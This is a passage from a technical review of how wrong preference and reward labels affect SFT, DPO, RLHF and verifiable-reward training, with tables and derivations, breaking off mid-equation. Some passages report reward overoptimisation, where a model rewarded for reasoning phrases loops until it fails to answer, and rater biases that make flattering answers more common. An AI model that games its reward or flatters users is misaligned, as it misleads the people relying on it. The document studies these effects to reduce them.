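To create labelling errors, the researchers flipped labels at random, drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model so that errors fell mostly on close calls, or added random noise to each answer's score before comparing them. All three methods did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the error rate matters more than the type of error. But none of the methods favours any particular kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't cover systematic errors. At high error rates, even the Bradley-Terry errors spread well beyond close calls. With the settings used for Reddit summaries, a pair with a reward gap of 3 gets the wrong label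 3% of the time when the overall error rate is 20%, and 32% of the time when it is 40%.

Random flips did very different amounts of harm in other experiments. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained only with SFT won 48% of comparisons with Google's PaLM 2-L on a planning task. After DPO, it won 83% with 10% of the labels flipped and 80% with 30% flipped. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a relative of DPO that leaves the starting model out of its loss. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 17.1 to 32.1 with the original labels, but only to 25.1 with 20% flipped, so the errors eliminated nearly half of the gain.

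### Correct rankings and weaker policies

These losses are compatible with the tests in which reward models kept most of their accuracy despite flipped labels, because the policy depends on the size of the reward gaps, which accuracy does not measure.

Suppose the starting model writes good and bad answers equally often, and a careful judge would always prefer the good one. With unlimited labels and an error rate of ε, RLHF produces this ratio of good answers to bad:

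$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SFT on demonstrations with the same error rate simply reproduces that rate. The share of good answers from each method would be:

| Wrong labels | SFT | RLHF, β = 0.5 | RLHF, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 94.1% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
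| 40% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 45% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% |

At every error rate below 50%, the reward model ranks the good answers first, so its accuracy is perfect, but the policy still gets worse as the error rate rises. With β at 0.5, the value in the Google experiment, going from 10% to 20% wrong labels reduces the share of good answers by 5 percentage points, and going from 40% to 50% reduces it by 19. The measured win rates fell in a similar pattern, although a win rate is not the same as a share of good answers.

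In this simplified case, RLHF gives better results than SFT whenever more than half of the labels are right. It is also more sensitive to labelling errors when the error rate is near 50%, because its results can fall further there. If more than half of the labels are wrong, which systematic errors can cause on some prompts, RLHF gives worse results than SFT.

With a limited number of labels, the ranking itself can fail before the error rate reaches 50%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out when this happens for DPO and related methods. They treated examples as points on a sphere, drawn from two clusters with opposite preferences, and studied a model after a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are far enough apart, the model orders nearly all new pairs correctly as long as

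$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - c\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and $c$ is a constant. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 brings the limit about eight times closer to 50%. When the clusters overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the calculation for reward models.

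Im and Li tested this on Llama models with statements that did or didn't express a certain attitude. Accuracy withstood higher error rates for a willingness to make acausal trades than for a desire to remove safety precautions, and the model's internal representations separated the first set of statements more clearly. One model can therefore handle more errors in a dataset than another. Like the reward-model tests, these experiments measured only whether the trained model ordered pairs correctly, not the quality of what it wrote.

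In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 10% or 30% of the labels used for DPO slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, and lowering β did not restore the performance achieved with clean labels. This is probably because a lower β compensates for the smaller reward gaps that random errors cause, but also magnifies whatever the model has learned from wrong labels by chance. *Impact of Preference Noise* reports that a stronger KL penalty (a higher β) generally failed to help too, and sometimes made results worse.

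### Weak supervisors at both stages

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) make the closest direct comparison of SFT and preference training in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. To get supervisors that make realistic mistakes on tasks with known answers, they mostly used small language models. They trained a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset. It then wrote demonstrations for the other half, and another copy of it, trained to compare answers, supplied the preference labels. They trained a larger model on both the demonstrations and the preference labels.

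The team did this with school maths problems, SQL database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the student should refuse. Supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and students had 7 or 70 billion.

On every task, the students did better after SFT than the supervisors they had imitated. They did worse than students trained on correct demonstrations, so they had also learned some of the errors. On school maths, the 7-billion-parameter student beat its supervisor but solved less than 39% of the test problems, so more than 60% of its demonstrations probably ended in a wrong answer. Preference comparisons with that share of wrong labels would on average teach the reverse of what people wanted.

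DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes did harm. On school maths, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth. For these runs, the team trained only on the 15% of comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident. When they used all of its comparisons, accuracy after one round was lower, at 32%.

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues replaced the supervisor's comparisons with ones based on the correct answers. DPO then improved the student, even after SFT on the flawed demonstrations. The bad comparisons were therefore necessary for the failure, although the flawed demonstrations also made DPO less effective.

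The supervisor's mistakes probably followed a pattern. It was trained to pick reference answers over answers from half-trained versions of the small model, but it then had to choose between two answers by the student. A classifier trained this way could easily learn to recognise the style of a reference answer instead of whether the answer is correct. The researchers describe the errors in their experiments as systematic. They also tried the version of DPO from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which corrects the loss for a known rate of random label flips, and it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

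### The dilemma over β

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to overoptimisation. They trained students on maths with values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 10. A weak penalty gave the largest gains when the comparisons were correct, but made the student worse when they came from the supervisor. With the supervisor's comparisons, a strong penalty kept the student too close to the SFT model to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations, and only a narrow range of values in between gave any improvement.

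The exponential tilt explains why a single value of β can't do both jobs. Suppose the student answers a certain type of problem correctly 5% of the time. Raising that to 50% means multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 19. At a β of 1, this takes a reward gap of 2.9, so the supervisor has to prefer the correct answer 95% of the time. At a β of 0.1, 57% is enough. But training at that β also multiplies by 19 the odds of any other feature the supervisor prefers 57% of the time, such as a tidy layout.

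If a developer instead has good demonstrations and wants only a small adjustment, a strong KL penalty is a precaution with little downside, because the starting model is already close to the target.

### Using comparisons to correct the demonstrations

The alternative that Ye and colleagues propose, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparisons to edit the SFT dataset. In each round:

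1. They split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a model on each half.
2. Each model answers the questions from the half that it did not train on.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. New answers that the supervisor prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with those it is most confident about.
5. They train a new student on the revised dataset with SFT.

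Refinement gave larger improvements than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. These are the percentages of school maths problems solved by the 7-billion-parameter student:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| DPO on new answers paired with demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
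| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The gain is modest, but the comparison is informative because an equally unreliable supervisor guided every method. DPO also declined when trained on pairs in which the supervisor had judged new answers against demonstrations (third row), so those judgements alone do not explain refinement's advantage. They still contributed, because replacing demonstrations without consulting the supervisor lowered performance on every task.

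A wrong comparison has a limited effect in refinement because it adds one bad answer to a dataset of thousands, which the next student learns only to imitate. In DPO, the same comparison contributes to a direction in which training keeps pushing the policy.

Ye and colleagues also tested human supervisors, which answers the objection that small models make peculiar mistakes. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general instructions, then about 30 seconds to compare each pair of answers, and were not allowed to look anything up. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter student, refinement kept improving on the original demonstrations and outperformed DPO. This is evidence about poor human labels rather than typical ones, because the workers were deliberately rushed.

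### Noisier data in Hausa

A more recent study also compares what extra, noisier data does for each method. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset into Hausa by machine. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and the other 7,000 stayed as they were. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the corrected examples or on all 10,000, and then applied DPO to each result. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Fluency and helpfulness are on a scale from 0 to 100:

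| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Fluency on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, all 10,000 | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 corrected | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT and DPO, all 10,000 | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Adding the uncorrected examples improved the SFT model on all three measures but made almost no difference after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that SFT could use the extra examples as varied Hausa text, while DPO needed a contrast between a safe answer and an unsafe one, and the uncorrected pairs often contained two safe answers of different quality. This is plausible because machine translation softened harmful language, which the human editors had to restore in the rejected answers. An error in the text of an answer can therefore make a preference pair almost useless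 even when its label is correct.

The results only weakly support the wider claim that SFT tolerates noise better. The larger dataset had lower average quality but also more than three times as many examples, and the team had no set of 10,000 corrected examples to compare it with. The DPO results are also suspicious. Both DPO models scored almost the same on every measure as the model with no training at all, and in one published example all three models answered a Hausa question in Chinese. DPO may have erased what SFT had taught, or the runs may have gone wrong in some other way. In either case, noise might have little to do with why the extra data didn't help.

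### Differences among preference methods

DPO may be one of the less robust preference methods. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using 500 labelled pairs, and had it label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the originals only 57% to 62% of the time. They trained five models on these labels with each of four methods, and an AI judge compared them with models trained on the original labels.

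The DPO models trained on the classifier's labels lost to their counterparts in all five cases, while the IPO models trained on those labels won three of the five. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers' scores, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a wrong label can move a DPO policy further. In *ROPO* (2024), flipping 20% of labels at random also hurt DPO more, lowering its win rate by up to 14.4%, compared with 5.0% for IPO.

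Other results from Galatolo and Beloucif make IPO's robustness look less useful. On the Nectar and UltraFeedback datasets, the classifier's labels were better than random, matching about 75% and 62% of the original labels for one small model. Yet IPO models trained on the classifier's labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons, while DPO models trained on the classifier's labels won nine of the same ten. A method that learns little from good labels will appear robust if researchers only measure how much its performance drops when the labels get worse.

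In the same study, DPO on 50,000 noisy classifier labels from HH-RLHF worked about as well as DPO on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels for four of the five models. The factor (1 − 2ε)² predicts about 1,000 to 2,900. The match is partly luck, since the classifier's errors were not random and the original labels also contain errors.

The most robust method also depends on the type of error. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels at random in one test and by answer length in another, so that shorter answers looked better. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noisy preferences, predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. A loss that assumes random errors can evidently worsen the effect of systematic ones, which fits the poor result of the corrected DPO loss in the weak-supervisor experiment.

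### What the comparisons leave open

Most of this evidence comes from DPO, but the usual claim about RLHF concerns a separate reward model and a policy that trains on its own fresh answers. Ye and colleagues chose DPO for its efficiency and stability and did not test PPO, though they collected new answers from the student before each round, which is closer to full RLHF. A separate reward model could reduce the harm from bad labels by pooling evidence from many pairs before the policy trains on any of it, or increase the harm by giving high scores to strange answers that nobody has compared. Overoptimisation occurs with both DPO and full RLHF, so the DPO results are reasonable evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

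The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, but the difference in ability between supervisor and student probably matters more. A 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one resembles a contractor judging work they couldn't do themselves, which is increasingly common, rather than one judging whether an email is polite.

DPO's failure with weak supervisors is not typical of its results on ordinary preference data. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback's original labels, including any errors. Across seven sets of prompts, the SFT versions won 4% to 45% of comparisons with the DPO versions.

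The weak-supervisor experiment also gave SFT and DPO different starting points. SFT started from a base model with most of its improvement still to come, while DPO had to improve a model that had already learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. A smaller gain from DPO therefore isn't in itself evidence that it is more sensitive to errors. The researchers tested correct comparisons after both good and bad demonstrations, but tested bad comparisons only after bad demonstrations. Testing bad comparisons after good demonstrations would have isolated the harm from the comparisons.

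Finally, error rates for comparisons and demonstrations are not directly comparable. Flipping one comparison does about as much harm as labelling two at random, so a fairer test might set 20% flipped comparisons against 40% worthless demonstrations. Even then, the answer would depend on the error rates tested, because SFT also degrades steeply once most demonstrations are wrong, as the GPT-4o experiment showed.

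A simpler experiment would avoid the problem of units by using one set of labels for both methods. Researchers would swap the "better" and "worse" labels in some preference pairs and use the resulting dataset to train two copies of a model, one with SFT on the answers marked as better and the other with DPO or PPO on the pairs. They would need to repeat this with random and one-sided errors, and at several values of β.

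## Is reinforcement learning itself fragile, or only the reward learned from people?

Reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of random error in its rewards, but errors that match the model's own mistakes do lasting harm, even without a reward model. This evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer against a reference answer or a set of tests. Because RLVR keeps the optimisation but drops the learned reward, it shows which of them is fragile.

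### How a wrong reference answer enters the reward

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to a question, and the program gives each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes an answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

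Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 12, and the model writes eight answers. Four give 12, two give 14, and two give other numbers. With the right reference, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the reference is mistakenly 14, the two answers of 14 get +1.7 and the other six, including the four correct ones, get −0.6. If the reference is mistakenly 5,000, no answer matches, so all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

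### Large gains from bad labels

In 2025, several experiments suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They also reported gains of 24.1 points from deliberately wrong labels and 13.8 from rewarding any answer in the required format.

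Random rewards contain no information about the right answer, so the model must have improved for some other reason. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much each update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and training on spurious rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2.

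Other researchers suspect the benchmarks are flawed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, where test problems had leaked into the model's earlier training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to memorisation shortcuts inside Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. If any of these explanations is right, a large gain on a Qwen model is poor evidence that the labels used to train it were good.

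Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, because fully random rewards did not work in their experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. The model started at 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.9% with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with 40% reversed. Training collapsed when they reversed 50%, which made the rewards fully random.

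These conditions made it easier to learn despite the wrong rewards. Performance levelled off within 150 steps, when the model had seen at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so it had little chance to learn any one mistake by repetition. Reversing the rewards on a question also favours all wrong answers equally, rather than one in particular as a wrong reference answer would.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, corrupted the reference answers themselves, by adding or subtracting small numbers and changing signs at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems and averaged its scores on six maths tests:

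| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 |
| Reward for format only | 28.7 |
| Correct labels | 35.9 |
| 60% wrong labels | 34.6 |
| 90% wrong labels | 31.2 |
| One problem, repeated | 35.0 |

Training with 90% wrong labels, which left roughly 120 correct ones, improved the model less than training on a single problem. (The recorded answer to that problem, 12.8, was slightly off, since the exact value rounds to 12.7.) A model that learned only to present its answers properly (the format row) achieved about 60% of the gain from correct labels. Correct labels added 7.2 points beyond that, of which training with 60% wrong labels kept 5.9 and training with 90% wrong labels kept 2.5. The errors therefore removed a larger share of the gain beyond formatting than of the total gain.

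### Were the wrong labels wrong?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the supposedly incorrect answers, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong labels. They checked 20 by hand and found that eight were correct. Correct answers had been marked wrong because the dataset recorded only one of several valid answers, or because the checking software failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Using GPT-5 models and further manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

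Training the same model on these labels gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding format alone. With only 10% of the labels wrong, scores fell by 1.5 points, and the drop grew steadily with the error rate. The model trained entirely on wrong labels also solved a narrower range of problems than before training, scoring up to 6.1 points lower when it could make several attempts at each.

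"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. A model trained with every label wrong did slightly better than the untrained model when given a single attempt. But Zhu and Kang's correction removes the most surprising part of the earlier claim, since the model learned nothing useful about mathematics from the wrong labels.

They also tested ordinary human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of plain English questions paired with database queries. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples (62%) and corrected them by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original. This is the most relevant result for developers, because nobody introduced the errors deliberately and the models were large.

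All of these losses are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy per percentage point of wrong labels. In the experiment by Chandra and colleagues, SFT on thoroughly bad maths solutions lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by about 0.15 points on the same measure. The models and tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the figures do not suggest that reinforcement learning is far more sensitive to wrong labels than SFT.

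### When random errors reverse learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error RLVR can take. Suppose a checker rewards right answers with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The outcome depends on the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A right answer earns $J$ more reward than a wrong one on average, so GRPO gives it an average advantage that is higher by $J/\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers $p$ then changes at the rate

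$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. If the checker misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, at a rate of ε, then $J$ is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped comparisons.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly changing the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems.

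| Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever right answers earned more reward than wrong ones. Surprisingly, it lost nearly all its ability when right answers earned only slightly less. The researchers suggest that the failing model may have written answers too long to finish, which the software scored as failures, pushing $J$ even lower.

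According to the theory, random errors above the threshold change only the speed of learning, and a model with noisy rewards eventually catches up. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because training stopped after two passes through the data. A KL penalty makes the threshold less abrupt, and the policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that moves closer to one extreme as the penalty's weight, β, gets smaller.

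The theory seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang, who found a loss at an error rate of 10% and no further improvement from longer training. However, Rad and colleagues drew a new random error for each answer, whereas a wrong reference is wrong every time its question comes up, so right answers to that question never earn a reward. For that question, $J$ is below zero if the model sometimes writes the recorded wrong answer and exactly zero if it never does, even if $J$ is high on average.

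### Wrong answers the model would write itself

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of wrong label active and inactive. An active label is a wrong answer the model has some chance of writing, and an inactive label is one it never writes. In practice, the boundary depends on how many answers the model samples. If it samples eight, a wrong answer with a 20% probability will appear at least once 83% of the time, and one with a 1% probability will appear 8% of the time.

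They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive errors they used text the model was unlikely to produce, and for active errors they used wrong answers the model had just written. The scores are averages over six maths tests and three tests of other subjects:

| Wrong labels | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other, inactive | Other, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
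| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active errors were worse throughout, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But between 30% and 70%, the difference on maths was under two points. The design also exaggerates the danger of active errors, because the wrong label changed to match whatever mistake the model was making. A fixed wrong label becomes inactive if the model stops writing that answer.

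Zhu and Kang's training runs show how a model learns active errors. Their wrong labels came from the model itself, so it earned rewards easily, on average 149% more than with correct labels. Its answers also became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop. The model's usual mistake already earned the full reward, so there was little incentive to find another solution.

Inactive errors aren't always harmless either. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. The model would rarely match a random number, but it could do so by luck. A single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, so training may have strongly rewarded lucky guesses, with no correct labels to counteract them.

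Sound labels can help even on mislabelled problems. With half the labels wrong and active, Yang and colleagues found that the model's commonest answer at first became more accurate on both sound and mislabelled problems. Only later did the mislabelled ones fall behind. Their explanation is that both kinds of problem share the same parameters, so learning to solve one helps with the other. In a simplified analysis, in which the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, it keeps gaining early in training as long as

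$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how well learning carries over between them. The limit is 50% if the help that carries over is as strong as the effect of the wrong label, 67% if it is twice as strong, and 33% if it is half as strong.

This would explain why tolerance differs so much between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the errors affected training from the start. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept improving at maths and science even with 70% wrong, but Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse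 when 50% or more of the labels were wrong. Qwen had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, so a few correct labels could presumably draw out methods that worked on many problems.

On maths, Llama learned wrong answers almost as easily as right ones, so its reward during training hardly changed with the share of wrong labels. Its written reasoning often did not support its final answers. Rahman and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, followed by SFT on worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model even when 70% of the labels were wrong. SFT without the extra pretraining was not enough.

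### From reference answers to human preferences

The same pattern appears when a reward model replaces the checker. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net of only 4% of comparisons, but it clearly beat the one trained with the 65% model. These reward models differed in how much training they had received, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of a reward model's overall accuracy than about the effect of wrong labels.

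RLVR can also overoptimise without human preferences. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first I need to", regardless of whether the answer was correct. The model's score on MATH-500 rose to 70.2%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. A consistently biased reward was enough to produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards.

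Reinforcement learning is therefore not fragile in general, and it can go wrong even without a learned reward. But learning the reward from people makes systematic errors more dangerous, for two reasons. A wrong reference answer directly affects one question, whereas a reward model can apply a rater's habit to every prompt. And when raters compare the policy's own answers, every wrong label affects training, because it favours something the policy has just written. Random errors among these labels mostly slow training, but a shared preference for a fault such as flattery makes that fault more common.

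## What reduces the damage from wrong labels?

Several methods work well against random errors, including extra votes, filters and corrected loss functions. Most of these do nothing about systematic errors, and some make them worse, because they treat whatever most labels favour as the truth. Correcting a systematic error requires information from outside the biased labels, such as a fact-check or a rater who knows more.

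### Collecting better labels

Clear instructions can reduce both kinds of error. They give raters a single standard, which is hard to establish among many crowdworkers, according to *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They can also warn raters about a known bias such as sycophancy, which OpenAI did not mention in its instructions to testers before the GPT-4o update. But instructions don't help a rater who can't tell that a statement is false.

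Expert raters help most with systematic errors on hard prompts. Suppose ordinary raters prefer a fluent but flawed proof to a correct one 60% of the time, while mathematicians do so 20% of the time. Switching to mathematicians then gives the correct proof the higher reward. On easy pairs, experts probably misclick about as often as anyone else, so it makes sense to save them for the hard ones.

Having several people judge each pair reduces random errors. If three raters each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

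$$3\,(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

Voting can't remove an error that raters share. In the third column of this table, each rater is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors are on pairs that every rater gets wrong. In the last column, each rater misjudges a confident falsehood 60% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse.

| Raters per pair | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | Most raters fooled |
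|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 68.3% |

Even for random errors, having several raters vote on each pair is often a poor use of money. By the earlier formula, a label with error rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one. At a 20% error rate, three single labels on different pairs are worth 1.08 correct labels, while one majority label from three raters is worth 0.63. Repeated votes make more sense for test sets, where each label has to be reliable, and for finding pairs that people disagree about.

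An audit, in which someone trusted rechecks a sample of labels, can reveal both kinds of error if the checker doesn't share the raters' bias. The results depend heavily on which labels are sampled. In the earlier example, raters mislabelled 32% of the pairs with a plain true answer and a confident false one, and such pairs made up a tenth of the dataset. A random audit of 200 labels would find about six errors, which looks reassuring. An audit of 200 pairs of that type would find about 64. Checkers also miss errors. Ye and colleagues mention ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" in which researchers later found flaws.

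### Filtering and relabelling

A developer who already has a noisy dataset can discard the labels most likely to be wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* tested a filter that converts the reward gap between two answers into a confidence level and drops pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, equivalent to a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs but still consistently improved the trained model when errors were more common on close comparisons. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data and lowered performance in every case.

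The filter did not reduce the error rate from random flips, which was the same among the remaining pairs at every threshold. It must therefore have used only the size of the gap and ignored whether the label agreed with it. The test also made filtering easier than it would be in practice, because the confidence levels came from the same reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and real developers have no such model.

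Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives sensible advice.

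As a check on the method, GPT-4 relabelled a validation set. Its choices matched the original labels for 16% of the most suspect pairs, 54% of those with a difference near zero, and 96% of those with the largest positive difference.

They then tried two repairs. One reversed the most suspect labels. The other used soft labels, which give the reward model a probability to match instead of a certain winner. For a close call, the soft label is near 50%. For the "tough one" pair, it gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.3%. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on each version, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts of each type:

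| Repair | Harmful prompts (wins–losses) | Ordinary requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing suspect labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Both repairs helped greatly with harmful prompts, but the evidence that they help with ordinary requests is weak. Soft labels did better overall, probably because they also preserve how strong each preference is.

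Relabelling will always reverse some correct labels. If GPT-4's choices were right, reversing the most suspect group of labels would introduce about one error for every five it fixed. A bias shared by the raters is a larger danger. Suppose they choose the flattering answer in 60% of pairs that contain one flattering and one honest answer. Reward models trained on their choices will score flattery higher, so the 40% of labels that favour honesty will be flagged as errors. Reversing those labels would raise the preference for flattery from 60% to 100%.

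*ROPO* describes a method that needs no other model. It alternates between training the policy and dropping the examples with the highest loss, and its loss gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. Hard but correct examples also have a high loss, so the filter can drop them too. To recover some of what is lost, the method samples new answers to the discarded prompts. On Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most 4%. According to the paper's theory, if 60% of sound labels agree on a pair and 30% of labels are flipped, the ordinary DPO loss can't reliably separate right labels from wrong ones until the policy's predictions are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

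*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes leaving out labels that conflict with those on similar examples. This should catch isolated errors, but not the same error repeated across similar examples, because those labels agree with one another.

### Correcting the loss

Another approach keeps every label and changes the training loss. The oldest version, label smoothing, gives the loss for the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and adds the loss for the opposite label with a weight of ε. This stops the model from becoming overconfident, but on average it has the same effect as flipping an additional fraction ε of the labels. In the earlier example where flips lowered agreement from 95% to 77%, smoothing with ε = 20% lowers the model's target further, to 66%.

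*Provably Robust DPO* subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $L_+$ be the loss for the correct label and $L_-$ the loss for the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the average of the new loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}(\hat{L}) &= (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+}{1-2\varepsilon} \\
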